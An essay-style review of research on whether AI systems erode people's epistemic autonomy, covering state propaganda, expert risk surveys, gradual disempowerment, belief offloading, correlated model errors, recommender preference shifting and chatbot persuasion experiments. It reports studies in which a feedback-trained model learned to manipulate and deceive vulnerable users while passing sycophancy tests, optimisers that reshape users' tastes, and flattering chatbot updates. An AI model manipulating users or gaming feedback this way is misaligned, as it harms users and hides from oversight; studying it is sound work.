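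Most dictators rule many people who want them gone. They can imprison their opponents and frighten everyone else, but the wish for change remains, and people may act on it when the police hesitate or the money runs out. Preference shaping could remove that wish. Grey and Segerie raise the possibility that the AI systems people use most will largely determine what they believe. A generation that had learned its history, its politics and what counts as a reasonable complaint from a government's assistant might sincerely support that government and re-elect it in an honestly counted vote.

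These people would also be hard to convince that anything had gone wrong. Even if they applied Christman's historical test and looked back at how the assistant had taught them, they might find nothing to object to, because the assistant had also taught them what is objectionable.

False beliefs sometimes die out because they harm the people who hold them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that this pressure could weaken as people's survival and success come to depend less on what they believe. As an example of how much harm a false belief can do, it cites the belief in witchcraft, which led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. In a country where AI systems ran the farms and factories, a false official doctrine might do the government very little harm.

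The same work gives a reason to doubt that AI could change people's values so thoroughly. People often won't accept a new moral or political view even when they can't think of an argument against it, and they might become more stubborn if they knew that machines were trying to persuade them. This stubbornness would make it harder for a new regime to spread its doctrine, but it would help preserve a doctrine that was already established.

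The propaganda states of the twentieth century are the obvious comparison. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still considerably more antisemitic half a century later than Germans born before or after them. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that after reunification East Germans wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans, and estimated the difference would take one or two generations to disappear. So a state that controls schools and the media can influence what people want for decades afterward.

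It is much less clear that this kept either regime in power. Both had prisons and informers as well as propaganda, so we can infer little from people's obedience about what they believed. The political economist Timur Kuran explained the sudden revolutions of 1989 by arguing that many East Europeans had been hiding their opposition, and that each protest encouraged more people to reveal it. East Germany's government fell even though many of its citizens still held some of the values it had taught them. We also do not know how long either regime would have lasted if Germany had won the war or the Soviet Union had kept supporting its allies.

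*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that AI influence is different in kind from traditional propaganda. Human propagandists work mostly from knowledge of their own culture, whereas an AI system can draw on huge amounts of cultural data to find what will persuade a particular person or group. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the two against each other. Older states could also arrest people for listening to a foreign broadcast, and a chatbot company has no comparable power. A government that had this power and also ran the only permitted chatbot would be much better placed to lock in its values.

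### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions.

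On average, the experts gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 under business as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. With precautions, the figure fell to 11%. One expert thought the risk would persist because the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it. Of all the experts, 23.5% included power centralization among the three risks that worried them most, ranking it second to weapons and cyberattacks.

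These figures are weaker evidence about control over beliefs than they may seem. The study defined power centralization as a concentration of power and resources among those with access to powerful AI, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. It counted both "authoritarian lock-in" and a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophes, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of money. A separate category covered the use of AI for disinformation, surveillance, censorship and propaganda. It is closer to the argument about influence, and 22.1% of the experts put it among their top three concerns.

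There are also reasons to be cautious about the 18%. Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralization, and people who answer a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records. They also found more disagreement about risks with no historical precedent to base an estimate on, and named power centralization as one of these. The study is good evidence that specialists take the concentration of power seriously, but it contains no estimate of how likely AI influence is to cause it.

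### Whether concentration leads to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself, and that anyone who thinks it would lead to one has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. They want every step in such an argument justified separately, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, the 88% figure for business use shows that there are few suppliers, but not that the three companies would steer people in the same direction or that their customers couldn't leave. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites the figure in support of a different concern, that failures in these services could affect many companies at once.

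An argument with five premises can also be much weaker than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Defenders might say that the later premises become quite likely once the earlier ones are true, since a company that can steer people undetected could also influence the employees who might expose it. That would justify higher probabilities for the later premises, but the claim would still need evidence. The calculation also applies only to gaining power mainly through persuasion, and the president who postpones an election can do so without a chatbot that is more persuasive than a human.

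The step from influencing people to preventing correction seems to have the least evidence. A company that wanted to prevent correction would have to worry about voters, rival companies' researchers, foreign journalists and its own former employees. It would also have little direct influence over the half of American adults who told Pew they don't use chatbots. A government that could silence critics and exclude foreign competitors would have fewer of these problems, so the argument is more convincing for an authoritarian state than for a company in a country with a free press.

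Irreversibility is also a very high standard. Sienicki and Sienicki use "permanent human disempowerment" only for a situation in which humanity has lost its influence over the future and has no realistic way to regain it, even if people still live comfortably. A government that used a national chatbot to stay in office for fifteen years and then lost an election wouldn't meet that definition. But it could do terrible harm in those fifteen years, so it would still be worth preventing.

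## The view that autonomy can erode without anyone steering

Both arguments so far involve someone who could steer what people think, either a company that could slant its chatbot's answers or a government that wants to stay in office. Other researchers think people could lose much of their ability to think for themselves even if nobody tried to take it away. It might be enough that people rely on AI systems, that companies train those systems to please their users, and that people and later systems learn from the output.

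Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, describe three ways AI could damage a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. One is persuasion and manipulation, which can be unintentional, as when a chatbot flatters users or agrees with whatever they believe. Another is cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do mental work. The third is feedback loops, in which people and AI systems learn from each other's output and draw on a narrower range of ideas. Yang and colleagues expect these mechanisms to strengthen one another. For example, a voter who has stopped checking a chatbot's replies is more likely to believe a flattering one, and what she then posts online may end up in the next model's training data. They also think AI could greatly improve how people reason, but not by default.

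### Beliefs that rest on other offloaded beliefs

Someone who saves a number in her phone has offloaded a bit of memory. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, extend this idea to beliefs and set three conditions: the person adopts a belief at least partly because of an AI system's output, she reasons from it or acts on it, and it keeps guiding her in other situations after the conversation ends. The conditions are matters of degree, and they think the first two can be enough for an early form of belief offloading.

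They distinguish offloading a belief from delegation. A voter who asks for the arguments on both sides of Measure C and then makes up her own mind has only delegated some research. But if she opposes the measure mainly because a chatbot's reply was against it, she has offloaded the belief.

Autonomy can also erode by accident. In one of the paper's examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, though nobody at the chatbot company had any view about where this person should shop. The newcomer keeps going there and gradually becomes part of a "posh" crowd, although a little thought about prices and friends would have pointed to Aldi.

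One offloaded belief can also support many others. Suppose the voter asks which local news sites are reliable, accepts the two the chatbot suggests, and reads them for a year. Her beliefs about rents, the mayor and the school budget now depend partly on that answer. Guingrich and colleagues use a psychological model called BENDING, which treats beliefs as a network. Changing one belief affects the others according to how closely they are connected to it, so a belief about whom to trust matters more than a belief about one rent cap.

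A mistake at the bottom of such a network is hard to find, because the voter has an article to support each of her beliefs and may have read every article carefully. Even if she stopped using the chatbot, she could keep all the beliefs.

The same could be said of someone who at sixteen took a teacher's advice about newspapers. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system generates or frames claims the user wouldn't have reached alone, rather than passing on a belief that someone already holds. I don't think this separates chatbots from good teachers, who also often give pupils ideas they wouldn't have reached alone. Scale is a better reason for concern. The teacher advised thirty pupils, and the teacher next door recommended different papers, whereas one chatbot can steer far more people the same way.

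Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) give another reason in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot merges its sources into one fluent answer. They call the result "epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and people feel they know something without having judged it. This can happen without anyone deceiving them, and even when the answer is true. They also hold that language models only continue patterns in text and never track what is true. That description of current models is disputed, but the point about users doesn't depend on it.

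Neither work measures how often any of this happens. Guingrich and colleagues call the size of the effects an open empirical question.

### Shared models and correlated errors

If five city council members use five different sources to look up whether Measure C exempts new buildings, and each source is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of the members will be wrong about 0.9% of the time. If they all switch to one chatbot that is wrong only 5% of the time, each member will be better informed, but the majority will be wrong 5% of the time, because when one member is wrong they all are.

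I made up these numbers, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that has the same form. A shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker who adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture.

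Using several chatbots would help only if they made different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Possible reasons include overlapping training data, similar post-training and a common architecture. Some of the answers may also have leaked into the training data.

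Part of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who sensibly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be too low on every head and too high on every tail. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right, the figure rises to 76%, even if their mistakes on the harder questions are independent.

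*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a stricter test by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Such agreement is harder to explain by the difficulty of the questions alone, since there are several wrong answers to pick from, although some are more plausible than others.

Feedback could make the problem worse over time. Wihbey (2024) points out in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* that models learn from the past, while democracies often depend on people expressing wants that nobody has recorded yet. If newsrooms and pollsters used AI to find out what tenants want, they might mostly get back what tenants wrote years ago. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a case of feedback that nobody planned, though it did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced a moody, hostile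 character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for other companies' models. Some of those models then produced a similar character after a few lines of prompting.

### Why a system that maximises clicks may change what people want

Beliefs are only part of the concern, since a system might also change what its users like. Consider a feed that shows a user one post a day. She clicks on 50% of varied posts. At first she clicks on only 30% of provocative posts, but three days of them change her, and afterwards she clicks on 80%. Over ten days, the expected clicks are:

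varied posts: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

provocative posts: (3 × 0.3) + (7 × 0.8) = 6.5

The numbers are invented. A system that maximises clicks over the ten days will show provocative posts, because the later gains more than outweigh the losses of the first three days. A system that maximises only today's clicks will show a varied post every day, because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. Both strategies have the same total after five days, and provocative posts lead from the sixth. The first system changes the user's tastes without anyone telling it to, or telling it that it can.

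Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this in general form. They use θ for everything about a person that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Leaving aside the state of the rest of the world, a system that learns from clicks or ratings as they arrive maximises

R(a₁, θ₁) + R(a₂, θ₂) + … + R(aₙ, θₙ)

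where R(a₁, θ₁) is the reward that the person gives the system's first action in her first state, and n is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up rewards. Because a₁ can affect θ₂, the system can increase the total by choosing things the person likes or by changing the person who does the rating.

They prove that influence is always optimal over a long enough horizon in one simple class of cases, where a person has two possible states and one action moves her permanently from the first to the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, every optimal strategy over such a horizon will change her.

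It is less obvious that this harms the user, who ends up clicking more and may be happy. Judged by her original tastes, though, ten provocative posts are worth only 3.0 clicks, compared with 5.0 for the varied ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, found the same pattern in a simulation. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one that maximised immediate engagement. Judged by the preferences users started with, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the other scored 1.99.

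The simulated users followed a model of preference change from economics, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which shaping users' preferences would help the optimiser meet its objective. The result shows that an optimiser can learn to do this, but not that commercial feeds have done so. A field experiment with X's feed was more realistic because it involved real users.

A shorter horizon solves only part of the problem. A system that optimizes only for today will choose clickbait, which wins a click now but loses the reader's trust later. A system with a longer horizon may avoid it. Carroll and Foote's paper compares eight possible objectives and finds problems with all of them. If a system always judges by a person's initial preferences, it may hold her to views she would otherwise have outgrown. Judging by her final preferences gives the system an incentive to make her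 easy to please. The most cautious objective permits only influence that every possible version of her would accept, which in some cases means doing nothing.

Training on user feedback can affect chatbots in a related way. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn approval from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded this. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model identified them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied. The trained models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they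 had before training.

Other AI models played the users. The vulnerable users' profiles hinted that they were gullible or overdependent, which probably made them easier to find than real vulnerable people. Still, nobody had instructed the model to target them.

The political result also complicates the worry about monoculture. A chatbot that agrees with everyone would leave a landlord and a tenant more certain of opposite views about rent control. Yang and colleagues say that feedback loops already make ideas more alike but could eventually lead to fragmentation.

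### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from individual users to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems did most of this work, people would lose influence that they never had to exercise deliberately, and voting and boycotts would also become less effective. This could happen without any person or AI system seeking power, as each company or ministry replaced some people with AI because its competitors were doing so.

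Kulveit and colleagues think harmful ideas would be less likely to die out if AI systems wrote, selected and summarised most of what people read. Ideas would then depend less on people to repeat them, and might spread because AI systems reproduce them easily. People might make more art than ever and enjoy it, but have much less effect on how their culture changed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing although their cultures are marginal in the states where they live.

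This kind of erosion differs from the lock-in of a government's values because it can happen without any government choosing it. It would also be harder to reverse by removing someone from office. For example, a state might try to protect human jobs while companies that had replaced their workers used the profits to lobby against those protections.

The argument requires AI to replace people across most of society, but today's AI-written songs and articles still have to attract human listeners and readers, who can ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that faster competition for human attention could itself produce more addictive material and more extreme ideologies before people learned to resist them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to a different assumption, that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people lost influence. The objection is fair, since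 a society whose institutions were failing might also struggle to build power stations and chip factories.

### Somebody still chooses the objective

Preference shaping may be unintended, but engineers decide what a feed maximises and over what period. Carroll and Dragan write that choosing a recommender also means choosing what it will do to users. In a simulation, they penalised the long-horizon system for shifting users' preferences away from those they started with or would have developed under random recommendations. The system's score, measured by users' initial preferences, rose from −0.08 to 6.21, while engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28.

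A company can reduce unintended drift if it measures it and accepts the trade-offs. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and withdrew it within days after users complained. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened its existing protection against sycophancy. There is no sign that anybody wanted a sycophantic chatbot, but the people with privileged access caused the problem and were able to fix it.

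Unplanned drift and concentrated control can combine. A company that learns by accident that its training moves users' opinions in a convenient direction can leave the training alone, without anyone ever writing an instruction to manipulate users. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI development contains hidden influences of this sort, which social dynamics can amplify and early intervention might reverse. Reliance also makes deliberate steering easier, since people who no longer compare sources are less likely to catch a slanted answer.

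But a company that can stop one system can't necessarily stop the whole process. If its change cut engagement by 30%, as in the simulation, advertisers could move to a rival that hadn't made the same change. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of competition to displace whoever resists. Correlated errors are even harder for one company to prevent, because they depend on what its rivals' models get wrong. Users also decide how much to check, although a company can make checking easier or harder.

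### Whether drift counts as domination

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent causes it. On Pettit's account, domination requires someone who could interfere more or less intentionally, so gradual loss of control doesn't seem to count as domination.

The answer is less clear when one company's feed is responsible. If the company has measured the change in its users' tastes and keeps the feed as it is, this looks like domination, for the same reason as knowingly leaving a latent bias in place. If it couldn't reasonably have known, it hasn't dominated them by changing their tastes, though it may still dominate them through its unused power to steer. I would put a company that suspects the problem but avoids testing for it between the two, but close to the company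 that knows, because it could find out whenever it liked and its users can't make it do so.

When all companies train their models on much the same text and the models make the same mistakes, no single company can change the outcome for everyone. Radical republicans could call this structural domination. On Pettit's narrower account, it is a shared loss, more like the decline of a language than subjection to a master.

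Erosion that nobody steers is still a loss of epistemic autonomy, but it is a separate problem from domination. A slave with a kindly master may reason as well as anyone, and a voter whom nobody dominates may have stopped working anything out for herself, so fixing one problem needn't fix the other. A law that prevented companies from secretly slanting their answers would protect the voter from domination, but a feed optimized for clicks could still change her tastes.

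### Evidence that people lose skills or become more alike

Marchal and colleagues warn that poorly aligned AI agents could cause "cognitive deskilling". They present this as a risk, not something researchers have measured across a population, and the direct evidence is narrower than their warning.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested a GPT-4 chatbot with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who had the ordinary version did 48% better on practice problems than students with no chatbot, but 17% worse on an exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The exam came soon after the practice, so the experiment shows that the students learned less, not that they lost a skill they already had.

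A study of Polish doctors comes closer to showing a loss of skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. Doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, and the comparison covered only a few months.

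The evidence on diversity also comes mainly from creative tasks. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that people who could use ideas from GPT-4 wrote short stories that readers liked better but that resembled one another more. *When ChatGPT Is Gone* (2024) tested whether this similarity lasts after people stop using the assistant. It found that the ideas of 61 college students remained more alike 30 days after the experiment, even though the improvement in their creativity had disappeared. The study was small, and it measured how similar the students' ideas were, not their beliefs.

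## The view that the danger is overstated

All of these arguments hold only if widely used AI systems can change what many people think. Many researchers who study persuasion doubt that these systems can do so to an alarming degree. Advertisers and political parties have spent huge sums on changing minds, mostly with disappointing results, and these researchers see little reason to expect chatbots to do much better. Some people also think the same systems could improve users' reasoning.

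### Epistemic vigilance

In 2010 Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues proposed that people have evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of mechanisms for deciding how far to trust what others tell them. If listeners believed everything they heard, speakers would exploit them until they gained nothing by listening. According to Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), a listener compares a claim with what she already believes, weighs the arguments for it, and considers whether the speaker is competent and means well. If the claim fails these checks, she mostly keeps her old view.

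*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) builds on Mercier's work. It cites a meta-analysis, which Altay co-wrote, of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants were good at telling true news from false, and they doubted true stories more often than they believed false ones. Simon and Altay also note that there is little evidence that married people adopt their spouses' politics, since they mostly choose spouses who already agree with them. If years of living together rarely change a person's politics, a friendly chatbot may not do so either.

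Vigilance works better against false claims than against omissions. The voter would not believe a chatbot that told her Measure C would abolish private property, but a reply that left out an exemption for new buildings could pass all of Mercier's checks.

People may also be less vigilant towards machines. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) suggests that AI-written text may not trigger checks that evolved for judging human speakers. That is speculation, and many people do judge chatbots as sources. In Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), 76% of American adults who never use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a reason. People who do use them may be less wary. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that telling people that AI models may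 have motives to persuade them cut political persuasion by about half. If the participants had already been fully vigilant, the warning should have made little difference.

### What campaigns achieve

In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published the best-known evidence that political persuasion is hard. They combined the results of 40 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and researchers compared those voters with the rest. In general elections, the contact had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. The average effect was also zero in nine additional experiments that Kalla and Broockman ran themselves.

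Online political advertising has also had little effect. Simon and Altay describe an experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable Americans an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months. The adverts changed turnout only slightly. In another experiment, researchers removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no effect on turnout, on what people knew about politics or on how much they liked the candidates.

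Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero persuasive effect applies to general elections, where most voters learn what they want to know from the party label beside a candidate's name. They found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters don't have that label to go by, and Measure C is a ballot measure.

### The attention bottleneck

Simon and Altay call attention the main bottleneck for AI-made misinformation. A message can't persuade anyone who never sees it, and voters already see more messages than they can take in. For a campaign that uses a chatbot:

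votes gained = people invited × share who start a conversation × share persuaded

Suppose the campaign against Measure C texts 100,000 voters an invitation to talk to a chatbot. If 2% of them start a conversation and the chatbot wins over 4% of those, the campaign gains 80 votes. A chatbot twice as persuasive would gain 160, which is still very few, because 98,000 people never talked to it. Better AI raises the share of users who are persuaded much more than the share of voters who start a conversation.

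Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of getting people to take part, at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. They concluded that chatbots weren't yet a substantial threat to democracy because campaigns can't easily find a large audience for them, but added that this could change if reaching people became easier. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, reports that campaigns are using chatbots more, though they still need to get people to talk to the chatbots.

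The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives two more reasons why influence might be weaker outside the laboratory. Being wrong has more serious consequences for people in real life than in an experiment, and they also hear opposing views.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Simon and Altay found little sign that AI wrecked the 2024 elections, despite some commentators' predictions. In a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Politicians' falsehoods seem to have mattered more. After large experiments on persuasive chatbots were published, Simon wrote in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that he still expected AI's effect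 on elections to be limited, because deeply held political beliefs are hard to shift.

The US midterms of November 2026 were a bigger test. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway voters*, spending on AI-generated political adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that over 90% of that spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advert showed Democrats in Greek armour hiding inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM", and the candidate it attacked won. Foreign operations also had trouble finding an audience, with three networks of China-linked accounts on X drawing attention mostly from one another.

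This is only weak evidence that the adverts failed. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and nobody knows whether the Republicans would have lost by more without the adverts. The claim that they failed rests largely on strategists' impressions, and many of the adverts were too absurd to deceive anyone. Some covert operations may still be undiscovered.

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that only 8% of adults had used a chatbot for information about the election by mid-October. About 40% of those users, or roughly 3% of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to vote. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, describe tests in which answers about when, where and how to vote were generally accurate 92 to 95% of the time, though the models did worse in Spanish.

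Given these figures, it is unlikely that a company swung the midterms by recommending candidates. The figures don't rule out influence through slanted answers to factual questions, and Bode and Groome say people ask such questions much more often than they ask for advice. The figures also may not include everyone who read an AI summary above ordinary search results.

Exaggerating the danger can also do harm. KPBS cites a survey in which 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Simon and Altay fear that such alarm could itself reduce trust in democracy and distract people from older threats such as voter disenfranchisement.

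### Conversations that reduced conspiracy beliefs

The best-known evidence that chatbots can help people reason is a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who each believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described their theory, gave their evidence for it and rated how strongly they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to change their minds, then answered their evidence over three rounds of conversation. A control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

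The chatbot conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, or about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such theories to meet emotional needs, so facts wouldn't change their minds. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated one misleading and none false. Simon and Altay note that the conversations didn't reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme. They take this as early evidence that chatbots persuade best when the facts support them.

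Under Bracker and van Woudenberg's account of epistemic autonomy, this is a good kind of influence, because the model responded to each participant's own reasons and let her judge the response.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real. They did better with an AI's help, but by the fourth week they had become worse at judging new items alone. The study was small, but it suggests that a chatbot can correct people's beliefs without improving their judgement.

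In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and another group of colleagues had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards did little to prevent this. But GPT-4o became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, and a corrective conversation afterwards undid the new beliefs. Truth seems to have some advantage, but much of it came from an instruction that the operator can leave out.

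### AI as a check on AI, and as an aid to deliberation

Users could also use one AI system to check another. The voter might paste a chatbot's reply about Measure C into a rival company's chatbot and ask what the reply leaves out. This should work better against a slant that one company has added than against mistakes that all the models share. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, including their own. Marchal and colleagues propose making AI systems' claims easier to test and recording where their information comes from.

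*Position*, a paper on democratic deliberation by Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), proposes something more ambitious. Citizens' assemblies often produce thoughtful recommendations, but they typically have only 50 to 200 members. A language model could ask thousands of people to reflect on their views, group and summarise what they write, and keep the discussion civil, all at little extra cost per person. Enríquez and colleagues want people to make the decisions themselves.

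Some evidence suggests that the summarising works. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that drafts statements a divided group can accept. In 2024 they reported that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But whoever runs such a system can influence what counts as common ground. If 5,000 residents commented on Measure C and the summary dropped a distinct objection from the 200 who rent out a single room, the other residents might never learn of it. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models often underrepresent minority views in summaries.

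### From campaign adverts to everyday advice

Research on campaigns mostly measures what happens when voters who have already heard a lot from both sides hear a little more from one. Consulting a chatbot every day is a different situation.

A chatbot's owner already has an audience. If 200,000 people vote on Measure C and 8% of them ask one company's chatbot about it, the company reaches 16,000 voters. At the same 4% success rate, it could shift 640 votes, eight times as many as the campaign that sent 100,000 texts. The 4% is invented, and it might be too high for a chatbot that hides its slant. It might also be too low, since *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries that moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more in many cases.

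Voters also trust campaigns and chatbots differently, because they know that a campaign wants something from them, whereas a chatbot presents itself as an assistant. Simon and Altay note that only 27% of people in one survey trusted generative AI for political news, but expect trust to grow as the technology becomes more accurate.

A television channel may be a better comparison for a chatbot than a political campaign is. In September 2020 Broockman and Kalla, whose work did most to establish that campaigns barely persuade anyone, paid several hundred regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the viewers knew more about events that Fox had barely covered, and had changed some of their political attitudes. They also became less likely to think Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something wrong. Much of the effect faded once they went back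 to Fox. The researchers found that a regular news source influences its audience partly through what it leaves out. That supports the worry about chatbots, although chatbot users, unlike television viewers, can ask about whatever they like.

Simon and Altay accept that a company might manipulate its own system. They think all but the subtlest attempts would come to light and provoke a backlash. A company that wanted to avoid this would therefore choose a subtle attempt.

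### Helpful uses and unchecked power

None of the benefits answers the republican objection. A kind master might teach his slave to read, which would improve the slave's mind without reducing the master's power. Similarly, a chatbot that talks someone out of a false conspiracy theory has helped that person, but its owner could still rewrite its instructions at any time.

Sceptics can reply that such a weak power hardly amounts to domination, but this is hard to reconcile with the conspiracy experiment. If three rounds of conversation with a chatbot can weaken a belief someone has held for years, people can't be so vigilant that it hardly matters who writes the chatbot's instructions.

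The campaign experiments do much more damage to the claim that someone could win a country mainly through persuasion.

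## How far and how long AI conversations change minds

Campaign adverts and canvassers rarely change how people vote in a general election, but a chatbot can talk to someone for longer than an advert lasts and answer their objections. Since 2024, researchers have run large randomised experiments in which an AI system argues for a position the researchers chose. These conversations changed stated opinions more than adverts or human experts did, but most of the change disappeared within months.

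### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for one side. The persuasive effect is the gap, in percentage points (pp), between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 pp doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides, since a voter whose support for Measure C rises from 25 to 35 still opposes it.

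Conversation itself seems to make AI more persuasive. In the British experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The unusually large size of the British experiments is a reason to give them more weight, but the two groups may also have set up their conversations differently.

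Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. The relationship was clearest among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way for ordinary conversation. It wasn't reliable among commercial models, which their makers post-train in undisclosed ways. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation.

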